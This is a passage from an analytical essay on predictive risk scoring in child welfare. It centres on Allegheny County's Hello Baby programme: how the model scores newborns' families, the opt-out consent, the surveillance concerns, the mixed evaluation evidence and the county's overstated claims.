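|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses it for every family and never tests it | 200 cases prevented | 200 cases caused | 40 prevented |
| Tries it on half of families for two years, then keeps or drops it | 180 cases prevented | 20 cases caused | 100 prevented |

Compared with immediate full use, the trial leaves 20 children without protection if the tool works, but spares 180 children if it is harmful. With these numbers, a trial is the best choice unless the agency is more than 90% sure that the tool helps or more than 90% sure that it does harm.

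The example assumes that the trial gives the right answer, but a small trial of a rare harm may not. It also leaves out the loss of privacy. An agency should still run the cheaper tests first, and should not try a model on live cases if the model fails on past ones.

### Hello Baby

An agency might avoid the hardest objections by using scores only to offer voluntary help. Wang and colleagues ask for more justification for a tool that imposes a burden than for one that offers an opportunity. Allegheny County has tried this approach since September 2020 with Hello Baby, a programme for families with children under three.

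The county had a good reason to start early. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023), almost 80% of local deaths and near-deaths from abuse or neglect between 2009 and 2016 involved children under three. In about half of those cases, nobody had ever referred the family, so a hotline tool could not have helped the child, however accurate it was.

*Hello Baby*, Lysy's retelling of a federal profile of the programme, describes a model that uses 59 facts from birth and county records to give each family a score from 1 to 20. Families scoring 19 or 20 can get a coach, a social worker and help with rent, childcare or treatment. Those scoring 17 or 18 are offered support from a neighbourhood family centre. Every new parent can use a phone line and a text service.

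*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) is the developers' report on the model, which they trained to predict removal before a child's third birthday. They used data on 52,520 births. In the test set, 19.9% of the children with the top score entered foster care by that age, compared with about 1.8% of all children. Those top-scoring children accounted for 54.1% of removals. (The paper calls the 19.9% recall and the 54.1% precision, but the labels should be swapped.) About four in five families with the top score would therefore not have lost their child by that age.

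The county later added families scoring 19 to the most intensive tier. If each score still covers 5% of births, the removal rate in the enlarged group can be at most about 18%, even if every removal falls within it.

Vaithianathan and colleagues consider false positives unlikely to harm these families, and see the main drawback as taking places that other families could have used. That is reasonable if a family can turn down the help without consequences. But the county scores families about six weeks after the birth unless the parents return an opt-out postcard they receive at the hospital. Only the services require their consent. New parents can easily overlook a postcard, so not returning it is poor evidence that they agree to be scored.

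Help can also turn into surveillance. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* web page describes the programme as "unaffiliated with child protective services", but the same county department runs both, and the model uses earlier child welfare referrals. Lysy quotes one partner organisation that did not want families to see it as part of child welfare. Another described pressure to keep contacting families who were evidently uninterested, to show the funder it had made every effort. Staff who visit homes generally have a legal duty to report suspected abuse, so accepting their help also means being watched. Parents need a binding guarantee that neither their score nor a refusal of help will count against them in an investigation.

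*Hello Baby* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) compared children born after the programme's launch with children born before it. Investigations and confirmed findings both fell significantly, which gives some reassurance that the programme did not draw more families into the system overall. Foster-care placements, the event the model predicts, did not detectably change.

It is less clear that Hello Baby caused the improvement. The county launched it in the first year of the pandemic and introduced other changes soon afterwards, such as offering services during an investigation without opening a case. Take-up was also modest. Lery and Benatar (2026) report in *Hello Baby* that outreach staff had contacted 79% of families in the top tier by 2023. About 41% enrolled, and 36% of those went on to use further services, which is at most 15% of the tier. The intensive services would have to be remarkably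 effective to reduce investigations across the county on their own, though lighter contact may also have helped. Huhr and colleagues say that a stronger causal claim would require the effect to last.

The evaluation was not fully pre-specified either. In Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby* (2024), a set of slides from February, the evaluators reported early outcomes but still had to construct comparison groups and finalise the outcome variables. The county has since claimed more than the evidence supports. In its *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists Hello Baby first among the initiatives it credits with reducing out-of-home placements, the one outcome on which the evaluators found no effect.

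Even a clear success would not show that the programme needed a model. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children with the top score were 5.5 times as likely as others to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. Choosing teenage mothers, or poor families at random, gave a ratio of about three. Those are weak comparisons, and a rule based on whether the agency had removed an older sibling would be a harder test. Parents could also understand such a rule.

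### What data cannot settle

Defenders and critics agree on several conditions. The agency should have to justify the tool, rather than families having to prove that it does harm. It should show that children fare better, not just that the predictions are accurate. Families should have a say in the design, and outsiders should be able to inspect the model. Among the critics, Wang and colleagues ask for most of this. Among the defenders, Allegheny County offers researchers the weights of its screening model on request, and Vaithianathan and colleagues call evaluation of Hello Baby "clearly the next step".

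They disagree about what a good result would permit. Suppose a trial showed that scoring every newborn's family prevented ten serious injuries a year, and that scoring only families who gave permission prevented six. Better research could make both numbers more precise, but it could not settle whether the county may score families who would have refused in order to prevent the other four injuries.
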